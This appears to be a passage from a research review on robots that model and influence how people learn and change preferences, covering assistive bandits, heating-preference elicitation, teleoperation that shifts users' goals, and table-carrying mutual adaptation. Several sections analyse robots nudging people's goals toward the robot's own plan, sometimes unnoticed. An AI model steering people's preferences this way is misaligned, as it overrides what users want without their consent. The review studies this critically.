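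Each simulated game had 50 rounds and four arms that paid 0 or 1. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each of five simulated learners. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best learner achieved alone. Across a wider set of strategies, those whose first five requests carried more information about the best arm tended to have lower regret when assisted (r = −0.82).

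The table shows how much the robot raised or lowered the total reward in a game, depending on what it assumed about the person. A person using Thompson sampling asks for each arm with a probability equal to their belief that it is the best. The upper credible limit strategy favours arms that might turn out well, with some random noise, and is used to model how people behave in bandit tasks. The Gittins index is a near-optimal strategy.

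| Person's strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy (10% random) | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what she liked left four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. A robot that assumed a mostly greedy learner helped every learner with room to improve. But a robot that assumed a near-optimal learner also harmed four of the five, so assuming that the person is learning is not enough. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss with the Gittins player to their approximate training method.

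In another version, the robot either pulled an arm itself or let the person pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms so that she could learn about them, then watched which ones she chose, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. A robot trained with someone who already knew the rewards skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful here because the person received whatever reward her chosen arm gave.

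No people took part, so the results depend on whether anyone learns in one of these ways. Later researchers fit a model of human learning to data, which would avoid the need to guess how people learn. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) moves towards more complex human strategies by letting the robot observe how much each arm's rewards vary.

### Recovering what the person believes

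Other researchers study an observer who only watches the learner. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) notes that the observer can rank the arms fairly easily, by counting how often the learner pulls each one, but has much more difficulty estimating how good each arm is. A good learner makes this harder still. The observer's error for an arm can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of pulls, and the number of times a good learner pulls a poor arm grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore lowers this limit on the error for a poor arm by only about 29%.

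Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to recover the learner's current beliefs, since those determine her choices. Their method suits learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems and how uncertain they are about it. The observer estimates these probabilities from her choices and works backwards to her beliefs. Suppose there are two options, her uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.1, and her choices follow a normal curve. If she picks one option 84% of the time, she believes it is better by about 0.20. At 85%, the estimate rises only to 0.21. But if the observer can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%, the answer could be 0.47 or 0.62. The method therefore works best while she is still exploring, and so far only simulations support it.

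When someone uses a recommender system, one mistaken choice can lead to another. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a user with fixed tastes that she doesn't fully know. The system offers her two items at a time and sees only which one she picks. She judges an item well only if she has tried similar ones, so if the system has shown her a narrow range, she may reject the item she would like most. She then learns nothing about it and rejects it again. Unlike random noise, her mistakes depend on what the system showed her before.

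Yao and colleagues' algorithm narrows the region of possible tastes after each answer, allowing for unreliable answers from an inexperienced user. They prove that over T rounds its regret grows roughly as T^(½+γ), where γ runs from 0 for a fast learner towards ½ for one who hardly learns. At ½ the guarantee is useless, because regret then grows in proportion to time. The user in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) rejects an item only when it seems clearly worse than the others, so she may accept one only out of curiosity.

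### Questions that are easier to answer in the right room

A person may also have settled tastes but struggle to report them for situations she isn't in. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) studies this in a home where a computer adjusts the temperature as electricity prices change. The right adjustment depends on how much discomfort the resident would accept to save money. She can judge this more easily for the temperature she is sitting in, or felt yesterday, than for a July afternoon when it is January. Perrault and Boutilier call their approach experiential elicitation.

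In a relative value query, the computer asks how much better one state is than another. For example, it might ask what saving would make it acceptable to raise the temperature by one degree for an hour. It doesn't need absolute values, because adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change the best way to run the heating.

In the model, her answer equals the true difference plus random noise with this standard deviation:

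noise = 0.05 + 0.05 × (distance between the two states + distance from her closest experience)

An experience's distance is the sum of its distances from the two states in the question, and it grows by 1% with each hour after the experience. Suppose the computer asks her about 20 and 21 degrees, with each degree counting as one unit. If the room is at 20 now, the noise is 0.15. If it is at 30 now but was at 20 a week ago, the noise is about 0.37. If she has only ever felt 30, it is 1.05. The burden of a question on her rises in the same way, and it is higher still when the two states are almost too similar to tell apart.

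The temperature the computer chooses therefore affects how well she can answer its next question. Perrault and Boutilier prove that ignoring this link can lead to arbitrarily large losses. In their example, only one of many states pleases the user, and she can reveal which one only when she is in a particular state. The system has to accept a penalty to reach the state where she can answer.

They tested the approach with real weather and price data from Austin, Texas, and simulated residents. The computer estimated each state's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each hour, it considered asking a question that compared two likely next states, and asked only if the expected improvement in its control of the heating exceeded the penalty for asking. The table gives average results over 1,000 hours, after subtracting these penalties. The discounted figures give more weight to earlier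 hours.

| Strategy | Total reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when the answer is worth the cost | $892 | $64.6 |
| Ask every hour, up to 200 questions | $861 | $55.0 |
| Ask every hour | $664 | $48.0 |
| Never heat, cool or ask | $514 | $57.3 |
| Know her preferences from the start | $1,248 | $124.6 |

The selective strategy did best because the system asked only about 180 questions, at a total cost of $58. Hourly questions cost $348 and led to only slightly better control. In a longer test that went from winter to summer and back, the system using the selective strategy asked more questions when summer came but not when winter returned, because it already had the answers it needed.

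The experiment linked control and questions in only one direction. When deciding whether to ask, the computer took account of where the resident had been, but it never warmed a room in order to ask about it. Perrault and Boutilier say that heating gives little reason to do this, and that their method would perform poorly on problems that give more. Their simulated residents are also right on average, however little they have experienced, whereas a real person in a freezing room may well overestimate how warm she will want it later.

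The temperature she wants changes with the season, although her preferences don't. In one typical setting of the model, she likes 17 degrees indoors when it is 5 outside, and 23 when it is 35 outside. One fixed reward function covers both cases because it takes the outdoor temperature as an input. A learner that left out the outdoor temperature would wrongly infer that her preferences had changed.

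### Users who get bored

Experience can also change how much someone enjoys a thing, and not only what she knows about it. Baraka and Veloso (2015), in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, modelled people who tire of what a robot keeps doing. Their robot, CoBot, carries objects to people's offices and displays patterns on a strip of lights. On each visit it chooses one light animation, and the person rates the visit from 0 to 10. A later thesis, Baraka (2016), in *Effective Non-Verbal Communication for Mobile Robots using Expressive Lights*, sets out three kinds of user:

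- *Conservative* users have one favourite animation but enjoy an occasional surprise. Their rating stays high for the first T visits in a row with the favourite, then falls steadily to a floor. T varies at random within a range.
- *Consistent but fatigable* users have several favourites and dislike surprises. They want a long run of one favourite, then a long run of another.
- *Erratic* users have no favourites. On each visit there is a fixed chance that they want a different animation, whatever has come before.

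If the conservative user's shortest run before boredom is 20 visits, a surprise after 10 visits earns only 45% of what it would have earned after 20.

The robot knows which kind of user it has and learns the details in two stages. With a conservative user, it first shows the animations in random order until she has rated each at least ten times. It takes the one with the highest average as her favourite and keeps others above a threshold for surprises. It then repeats the favourite and tracks a moving average of her ratings. When the average drops by more than noise would explain, the robot records the length of the run, shows one surprise and goes back to the favourite. From the mean μ and variance σ² of the run lengths, it estimates the range of T:

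shortest and longest run = μ ∓ (√(12σ² + 1) − 1) / 2

For example, a mean of 25 and a variance of 10 give a range of 20 to 30. With a fatigable user, the robot responds to a drop by starting a run of another favourite. With an erratic user, the robot skips the first stage and estimates the chance that the user wants a change as 1/μ.

In 1,000 simulated trials with a true range of 20 to 30 visits, the average estimates were 20.9 to 30.8 for the conservative user and 21.7 to 27.0 for the fatigable one. For the erratic user, the robot estimated a 7.9% chance of wanting a change, and the true figure was 8%. The simulated users followed their profiles exactly, so the results show that the rule can recover this form of boredom, but not that office workers get bored this way. Baraka warns that asking for a rating at every visit might have a negative social effect.

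Boredom in these models is a reactive change, because the robot causes it by repeating itself. The erratic user's wish for something new is closer to spontaneous change, since its timing doesn't depend on what the robot has shown her. In all three models, her ratings change according to a fixed rule. Whether her preferences have changed depends on whether "preferences" refers to the animation she wants today or the sequence of animations she would like over a year.

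### Telling discovery from change

Someone who discovers a preference gets a better estimate of what she already liked, while someone whose preference changes comes to like something different. The commuter who asked for the motorway twice and then switched to the back road was discovering her preference, but someone who had always known her tastes could just as well have made the same requests if those tastes had just changed.

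A robot could separate the two cases by asking her before each trip how much she expects to enjoy it, and afterwards how much she did. If she is discovering a fixed liking, her ratings after the trips should vary around a steady level while her expectations move towards it. If her liking is changing, the ratings should drift too. None of the systems above collects both expectations and ratings. The robot in the assistive bandit receives requests, CoBot collects ratings after each visit, and the heating system asks for comparisons.

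Both answers together could still mislead. A rating can reflect relief that a trip went better than she feared. Her enjoyment can also fall because the back road now has roadworks, even if her tastes are the same. Sharot's blind-choice experiment showed that ratings can rise after a choice without any new experience of the thing chosen. So a shift in ratings that follows her choice, whatever the trip was like, points to a change in liking.

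The amount of experience a person had before a shift also helps indicate whether the shift was discovery. Under the commuter's rule, one enjoyable trip raises an estimate of 50% by ten percentage points after two earlier trips, but by only one point after 48. A sudden reversal after years on the same road is hard to explain as discovery, unless she weights recent trips far more heavily than this rule does.

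A break can help identify boredom. In Baraka's models, ratings recover when a new run of a favourite begins. This suggests that a person who was only bored should enjoy the old animation again after a rest, while someone who has learned that she dislikes it, or has come to dislike it, should not.

An experimenter could also randomize the order in which people try the options. Half of a group of commuters would start with the back road and half with the motorway, and everyone would then take both roads many times. If the commuters are discovering fixed tastes, the two groups should end up with similar preferences on average. A lasting difference would suggest that the order had changed what people like. The cars would have to take everyone along both roads enough times, because otherwise people who gave up on one road early would look as if their tastes had changed.

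Theoretical guarantees for assistance are much weaker when preferences react to the robot. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who knows what she wants in each round and an assistant who sees only her actions and the resulting reward. Their guarantees hold even if her preference changes every round, but only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits concern an adversary who can choose each new preference to defeat the assistant, and a person who gets bored after 20 to 30 visits is far more predictable than such an adversary.

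## Learning how a person's goals change with what they see

In the assistive bandit, a robot that guessed wrongly how a person learns often left her worse off than she would have been without help. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead fit a model of human learning to data. They study teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot, for example with hand gestures, while the robot blends its own corrections into her commands.

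Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm relies on an internal model, her current estimate of how the arm moves, how the world works or what she wants. She may think the arm has no inertia, then learn otherwise when it lags behind her gesture. She may also switch goals when another turns out to be easier to reach. The robot partly controls what she sees, so it also influences how her internal model changes.

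### A rule for how someone learns

Write θ(t) for the person's internal model at step t, x(t) for the state of the world, including the robot, and u(t) for her action. Tian and colleagues assume that her next internal model depends on the one she started with and on everything she has seen and done since:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(0); x(0), …, x(t+1); u(0), …, u(t))

The robot's actions don't appear in this equation. They affect her only by changing the states x that she observes.

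The function f is her learning rule. Cognitive scientists often model learning as Bayesian inference, but people also make systematic errors and overlook part of what they see. Tian and colleagues therefore don't assume a particular form for f and represent it with a transformer, a type of neural network that works well on sequences.

Nobody can record θ, so the method needs an assumption about how it produces her actions. Tian and colleagues treat her as noisily optimal:

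P(u | x; θ) = exp(Q(x, u; θ)) / (integral of exp(Q(x, u′; θ)) over all possible actions u′)

Here Q is the total reward she expects if she takes action u now and acts as well as possible afterwards, given what she currently believes and wants. This is the softmax choice model again, but her options are now all the movements she could make. The idea that mistakes can be sensible actions based on a wrong internal model is older, and Reddy used it in a doctoral thesis to design interfaces that correct for users' false beliefs about how a system works.

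The robot learns f from demonstrations by people who are still learning. It looks for the network weights φ and the starting model θ(0) that make their recorded actions most probable:

maximize over φ and θ(0): the sum, over all demonstrations and steps, of log P(u(t) | x(t); θ(t))

where each θ(t) comes from applying the learning rule to what the person had seen by then.

### Making the problem solvable

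The problem is intractable in this form. Computing Q means working out the best way to act from every state, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Because θ changes at every step, the robot would have to solve a new one for each step of each demonstration. It would also have to compute how small changes in θ affect Q, because training a neural network requires gradients.

Tian and colleagues get around this with a linear-quadratic approximation, a standard tool of control theory. They assume that the person thinks of the robot's movement as linear and that her reward is quadratic:

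next state = A x + B u

reward = −xᵀQx − uᵀRu

The matrix Q (not the function Q above) sets how much she minds being away from her target, and R sets how much she minds effort. The best action then has an exact formula, and her actions are normally distributed around that action. The formula depends on the solution of the Riccati equation, which gives the long-run penalty for being in each state. Researchers had already worked out how that solution changes with A, B, Q and R, so the robot can compute the gradients it needs.

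Suppose a woman uses a joystick to move a gripper along a rail, and wants to drop an object into a tray at 10 cm. The gripper starts at 0 and moves exactly as far as she pushes. If she minds squared distance and squared effort equally, the Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.62. Her best push is P/(1 + P), or about 62%, of the remaining distance:

average push = 0.62 × (θ − x)

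Her pushes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.44 cm. With a goal of 10 cm, she pushes about 6.2 cm from 0. If her goal hasn't moved, her next push should be about 2.4 cm. If she pushes 3.5 cm instead, a goal of 11.8 cm makes that push most probable, about 30 times as probable as a goal of 10 cm does. Fitting the learning rule means finding one that predicts such shifts from what she saw just before them.

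### Goals, weights or physics

The meaning of θ depends on which part of the model the researchers allow to change. It can be the goal, as for the woman at the rail; the reward weights Q and R, which represent her preferences about how to do the task; or A and B, which represent her beliefs about how the robot moves.

A change in a person's beliefs can be hard to tell apart from a change in her goals. Suppose the woman now pushes 78% of the remaining distance instead of 62%. She may have come to believe that the gripper moves only half as far as she pushes. Or she may still believe that it moves the full distance, but mind distance from the tray about 2.8 times as much as before, relative to effort. At every position on the rail, her average push is the same in both cases. The model predicts more scatter in the first case (0.55 cm against 0.33 cm), but a robot could use that difference only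 if its assumptions about her noise were almost exactly right.

Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by letting only one kind of thing change at a time. In their experiments on physics, the person knows the objective, and in those on objectives, she knows the physics. This makes the problem manageable, but the researchers have to decide in advance whether the robot will interpret a change in behaviour as a change in what the person wants or in what she believes.

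### How a robot can move a goal

To plan with the fitted rule, Tian and colleagues add the internal model to the state of a Markov decision process, so each state is a pair (x, θ). The robot's action changes x, the new x changes θ through the learning rule, and θ changes what the person does next. They train the robot by reinforcement learning on interactions simulated with the fitted rule. Since θ is hidden, the robot has to rely on the network's estimate of it.

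Suppose only a second tray, at 20 cm, has room for the woman's object. The gripper moves by the average of her push and the robot's. She doesn't know the robot is pushing, so she takes each movement of the gripper as a sign of where she is heading and shifts her goal a fifth of the way towards the goal it suggests. The table leaves out the noise in her pushes.

| What the robot does | Her goal after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps |
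|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on her pushes unchanged | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| Pushes towards the tray at 20 cm | 11.0 cm | 12.7 cm | 15.2 cm |
| Pushes as if the tray were at 30 cm | 12.0 cm | 15.4 cm | 20.4 cm |

Exaggeration works faster, but it overrides more of what she is trying to do. If the robot's penalty is the squared difference between her push and the gripper's actual movement, its first exaggerated push incurs four times the penalty of an ordinary push towards 20 cm. The penalty disappears once her goal matches the robot's, so a robot that plans ahead may do better by pushing hard early and then stopping.

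### Tests with simulated people

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose real learning rules they knew. For each task, they fitted a learning rule to 50 demonstrations with random starting positions and random robot actions. As in the example, the robot's movement was an equal blend of the person's command and its own.

Two tasks concerned physics. In one, the person kept a lunar lander upright without knowing exactly how strongly its engines would turn it. In the other, she guided a robot arm that lagged in one direction because of a defective motor. Some simulated people adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, to make that observation more probable. Others made this adjustment only when it would be large enough. For both kinds, the network's error in predicting θ fell as it got better at predicting actions, although it was never given θ during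 training.

The robot earned reward for bringing the person's beliefs closer to the truth and lost reward for intervening. It corrected her beliefs significantly faster than she corrected them alone or with random disturbances, and about as fast as a robot that knew her real learning rule. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, it also stopped intervening without being told to. In the fourth, which paired the robot arm with the learner who ignored small discrepancies, she stopped learning before her beliefs were right, so the robot had to keep correcting her.

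The other two tasks concerned objectives. In Goal Influence, the person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has enough room. In Preference Influence, she wants to move the gripper to a cup in a straight line, but the robot knows that grasps tend to fail that way and that coming down from directly above works better. Tian and colleagues compared four robots:

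- *Learning Assist* plans with the fitted learning rule.
- *Oracle* plans with the simulated person's real learning rule.
- *Static Assist* doesn't take into account that people learn.
- *Random* disturbs her actions at random.

Apart from the random one, these robots were rewarded only for doing the task the right way and intervening little, not for changing the person's mind. Learning Assist nevertheless put in more effort early on, which brought the person's objective into line with its own. It then needed to help less and had a lower task cost. Static Assist pushed too weakly to change the person's objective, and after repeated conflict it stopped pushing and carried out her commands unchanged. Tian and colleagues show the comparison only in graphs of the person's internal-model error, the robot's effort and the task cost, and give no figures for any of the four robots.

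The result shows how a robot can come to influence people's goals simply because it aims to be useful. Any robot that models people's goals as changeable, and is penalized for disagreeing with them, has an incentive to change those goals.

How far the result applies to real people depends on the simulated learning rules. One simulated person shifts her objective in the direction that makes the arm's latest movement more probable, and the other uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about which objective is right. Both treat the blended movement, half of which is the robot's, as evidence about what they want. This resembles the theory that people work out their preferences by watching their own behaviour. But the simulated person in Goal Influence changes trays without noticing that the others are too full. A real person might look into the trays or resist the robot's push.

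### Who decides which goal is right

Tian and colleagues openly assume that the robot "knows best". They give it the correct internal model, θ*, and count influence as help when it moves the person's θ towards θ*. This is reasonable for physics, since anyone can measure how far an arm lags.

For objectives, the assumption works in their two tasks because each involves a fact that the person would care about, since she wants the object to fit and the grasp to succeed. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could describe her reward as fixed and only her subgoals as changing, although they expect that robots will often fail to represent this distinction. On that description, the robot corrects a mistake about means without changing what she ultimately wants.

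The same mathematics would apply if there were no such fact. If she prefers the straight path because she likes how it looks, a robot with a different θ* would still push her towards its own path. And if the robot is mistaken about which tray has room, it will move her goal to a full tray just as quickly. Her commands will then match the robot's plan, and an observer could easily take this as confirmation that the plan was right. The method cannot detect that θ* is wrong. Deciding which of a person's preferences a robot should serve is a separate problem.

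### Ten people and a lagging arm

The study with real people dealt only with physics. Tian and colleagues asked participants to steer a robot arm by moving an index finger in front of a webcam. The arm had to visit four points on a table in a diamond pattern. Software consistently biased the arm in one of two directions, so that it behaved like an unfamiliar robot.

Recordings of twelve people learning to steer the arm without help provided the data for the learning rule. Ten others then took the test. Each used the arm with one bias while the robot taught them and with the other bias while it did not, in varying order. They made three attempts of about a minute under each condition, and practised with the normal arm in between to reset their expectations. All 22 people were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds.

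The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, much as the robot in the table pushes beyond the tray. Tian and colleagues could not observe what participants believed, so they measured how far each action was from the best one for the arm's real physics. Participants' actions were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). But their ratings of their own performance (p = 0.69) and of how well they understood the arm (p = 0.30) did not differ significantly between the conditions.

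The study is good evidence that a robot can plan interventions that improve how someone steers it, at least for a few minutes. It provides no evidence that a robot can change what someone wants, because the experimenters set the four points and everyone tried to reach them. Tian and colleagues also don't describe a later test on the biased arm without teaching, so participants may have learned how the arm behaves or only adjusted to it while the robot was intervening. The network's training data came from twelve people who had learned alone, so it had to predict reactions to a robot's interventions without any examples of them.

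An earlier experiment came closer to testing whether a robot's movements change people's goals. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), 99 people chose between three bins of unfamiliar sweets, which they could keep. An eye tracker estimated which bin each person favoured. Before they chose, a robot arm moved towards the bin ranked first by this estimate, moved towards the one ranked last, or stayed still.

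Among the 33 people who saw the arm move to the first-ranked bin, 42% chose it, compared with 33% of those who saw no movement, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.61). Movement towards the last-ranked bin had no significant effect either (p = 0.75). With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Some comments suggest that the movement did matter, but in different ways. One participant felt that the robot wanted a particular bin and switched to another because of it. Another briefly considered switching away from the bin the robot had moved to, but stayed with it to make the robot's job easier. Reactions like these could cancel out in an average. They would also be a problem for Tian and colleagues' method, which fits one learning rule to everybody.

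### People who notice the robot

The action model assumes that the person plans as if the robot were doing nothing. Tian and colleagues say this suits someone who is working alone or is unaware of the robot's guidance. In the rail example, suppose the woman still wants the tray at 10 cm but has worked out that the robot is pushing towards 20 cm. The robot pushes 12.4 cm and the gripper moves by the average of the two pushes, so she can get the 6.2 cm she wants by not pushing at all. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it will infer that she wants the gripper to stay where it is, and so mistake her change of strategy for a shift in her goal away from 20 cm.

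People seem to adapt in this way. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people play a game in which they steered a spiked ball into bubbles. In one round they had full control, in another the computer blended their commands equally with its own, and in a third it used their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted. With equal blending, ten people said they steered in a general direction, often leaving the fine aiming to the computer. Only three described steering in a general direction under full control. When the computer did all the steering, ten pressed keys roughly at random and eight gave as little input as possible. The recorded key presses matched these accounts, since people changed direction less as the computer did more of the steering (p < 10⁻⁶).

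In a second study, 30 passers-by steered a robot arm to pick up a cup while the "assistance" pulled it towards arbitrary points elsewhere. They succeeded in 35% of their first 120 attempts. Aronson and Short argue that they could not have succeeded without adapting to the pull. The study had no comparison group without assistance, and the small improvement with practice could be ordinary skill with a joystick, so the game is the stronger evidence. One participant in the arm study described first moving the joystick around just to see how the arm responded. This conflicts with another assumption in Tian and colleagues' model, that a person always acts on her current estimate and never tries something in order to learn. In both studies, people's objectives stayed the same while their strategies changed.

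Several later projects change how the robot models the person. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) starts from the observation that an operator who can't tell what goal the robot has inferred doesn't know what help to expect, and its human model allows for feedback from the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) uses level-k models to estimate how the operator reasons about the robot. In these models, a person at the lowest level ignores the other party, a person one level up acts as if the other party ignores her, and so on. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) avoids any assumptions about the user by analysing the assistance itself as a dynamical system that she has to control.

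*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) makes its prediction of the person's goal depend on what the robot plans to do. On average, this narrowed the range of human actions the robot had to guard against, so it can be less cautious. The tests included a stubborn simulated person whom the robot could not influence. That case matters because a robot that counts on someone giving way may be dangerous if they don't.

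A robot can also influence people's actions to learn their goals without changing those goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot steers the interaction towards states where the person's next action will reveal more about their goal. If the woman at the rail could push only 2 cm at a time, her first push would look the same whichever tray she wanted. A robot that first moved the gripper to 15 cm could tell which tray she wanted from the direction of her next push.

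The learning rule may change with experience. Tian and colleagues fit it once, and their participants spent only a few minutes with the teaching robot. Someone who used it every day might realize that it exaggerates and start to discount what it shows her. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) counts the method among those that work in short encounters, and reports that people gradually adapt to robots that influence them and learn to avoid or ignore them.

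## Teammates who switch to the robot's way of doing a task

When two partners carrying a table try to turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move until one of them gives way. They notice the conflict immediately, whereas a person steering a robot arm may not notice the robot's corrections. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) derives when a robot should keep to its own plan and when it should follow its partner's.

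In one task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (Goal A) or faces away from it (Goal B). Goal A works better because the robot's forward-facing sensor can then detect the exit. Someone who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer Goal B. If the robot always follows such a person, the pair performs worse, but if it never does, the person may stop trusting it.

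### A partner with a short memory

The robot predicts its partner's behaviour with the bounded-memory adaptation model, which *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) had introduced a year earlier. The model assumes that the person is always following some mode. Here a mode is a way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise at every step, whereas in the driving study it was a mood with its own reward function. When the partners' modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, called the person's adaptability. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches after a single disagreement.

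In the model, the person remembers only the last k steps and takes each partner's mode to be the one that partner followed most often in those steps. Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1 in a pilot with 30 people. In 23% of cases the pair switched back and forth, like two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Suppose the person has twice turned the table towards Goal B while the robot turned it towards Goal A. Both then switch at once, so the person tries Goal A and the robot tries Goal B, and next the person goes back to Goal B. With k = 1, Goal B counts as the robot's mode because the robot has just tried it, so the person seems to be giving way. With k = 3, the value used in the main experiments, Goal B still counts as the person's own mode, and the same action counts as a refusal.

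The robot plans with a MOMDP because most of the state is visible in this task. It can see the table's angle and both partners' recent actions, and only α is hidden. The robot considers five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and assumes the person's value stays the same throughout the task. In this model, the robot's actions can change which plan the person follows, but not how readily they switch.

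### When to insist

Suppose the robot turns the table towards Goal A, its partner turns it towards Goal B, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for the five values of α. The robot learns nothing about α from the first clash, because the person hadn't yet seen what the robot would do. After that, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by α if the person switches and by 1 − α if they refuse, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The data table leaves out the small chance of a random action that the full model allows for.

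| What the partner has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clashed once | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Adaptable partner: then switched | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Stubborn partner: then refused once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Stubborn partner: then refused twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

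The average α is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will switch at the next step. With the adaptable partner, the robot simply carries on towards Goal A. With the stubborn one, it has to weigh a better result against more delay. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give Goal A a reward of 20 and Goal B a reward of 15, and multiply rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. If giving way always ends the dispute at once, it is worth 15. If the robot insists once more and gives way only after another refusal, the expected value is

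20p + 0.9 × 15 × (1 − p) = 13.5 + 6.5p

where p is the chance that the person switches. Insisting is therefore better when p is above about 23%. It is worth 16.75 after the first clash, 15.13 after one refusal and 14.58 after two, so the robot insists twice more and then follows the stubborn partner to Goal B. If Goal B were worth 19 instead of 15, the robot would need p to be above 66% and would give way straight after the first clash.

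### How many people switched

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran their main experiment online with videos, so nobody lifted a real table. Participants chose a goal and then clicked buttons to turn the table. To make Goal B more attractive, the researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly that way, and they excluded anyone who still preferred Goal A. The final sample of 69 people worked with one of these robots:

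- The *fixed* robot always turned the table towards Goal A, so everyone had to follow it to finish.
- The *mutual-adaptation* robot used the planner described above.
- The *cross-training* robot began by turning towards Goal A, then swapped roles with the person and learned their preference from what they did.

With the mutual-adaptation robot, 57% of people ended at Goal A, compared with 26% of those with the cross-training robot (p = 0.036, with 46 people in the two groups). People also rated the mutual-adaptation robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested whether people rated the mutual-adaptation robot more than half a point worse than the cross-training robot on a five-point scale, and could rule this out for the robot's trustworthiness, its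 actions and the quality of the collaboration.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version for tasks in which only the robot moves the object and neither partner knows the other's goal. The pair again did better than when the robot strictly followed the person, and people still trusted the robot.

### Did anyone come to want the new plan?

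The 57% figure is based on the table's final position. Anyone who had chosen Goal B and finished at Goal A counted as having adapted, whether the robot had convinced them or they only wanted to finish a task that paid 50 cents. The questionnaire included the statement "HERB made me change my mind during the task", but Nikolaidis and colleagues don't discuss the answers. No item asked which goal participants would now choose. In their comments, some people who adapted said that the robot's programming made it move that way, or that it probably couldn't move backwards. These people had changed their beliefs about the robot, which gave them a good reason to give way, but they may not have preferred its plan.

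In another experiment, 43 people did the task four times, and the robot reset its estimate of α halfway through. Everyone who had adapted in the first half finished at Goal A again in the second. This suggests a lasting change, but the robot again began by turning towards Goal A, so they may have been avoiding another disagreement with it. Their choice would have been better evidence of what they wanted if the robot had waited for them to move first.

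The people who refused to adapt came to trust the robot more during the first half, yet only 13% of them switched in the second. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to switch as their trust grew. They suggest that these people had succeeded by doing the task their own way and were confident it would work again.

In a further experiment, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where each partner had to pick a side. The robot always started on the side the person preferred. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again, whereas those who had adapted split evenly between adapting and refusing. Some of the refusers said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. Their strategy had changed in reaction to the robot's behavior, which a model with a constant α can't represent. The problem may get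 worse when the same partners meet many times.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested how speech affects switching by giving the table task to 151 people, who each worked with one of three robots. With a silent robot, 60% ended at Goal A. With a robot that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, but the increase was not significant. With a robot that could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. Trust in the robot that gave orders was equivalent to trust in the silent one, but the researchers could not establish this for the robot that claimed to know best.

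An order tells people what to do without giving them any reason to prefer it, so this result suggests that many of them were going along with the robot. However, the other sentence didn't contain a reason either. In it, the robot only claimed to know better, which many participants doubted. A follow-up with the more assertive "I know the best way" raised the figure to 90%, again not a significant difference, and people still seemed unconvinced. Neither sentence mentioned the sensor that makes Goal A better, and knowing about it might have led people to prefer that goal.

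Later work by some of the same researchers allows for this distinction. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues model people who learn what the robot can do and change their actions "without adopting the robot policy as their own".

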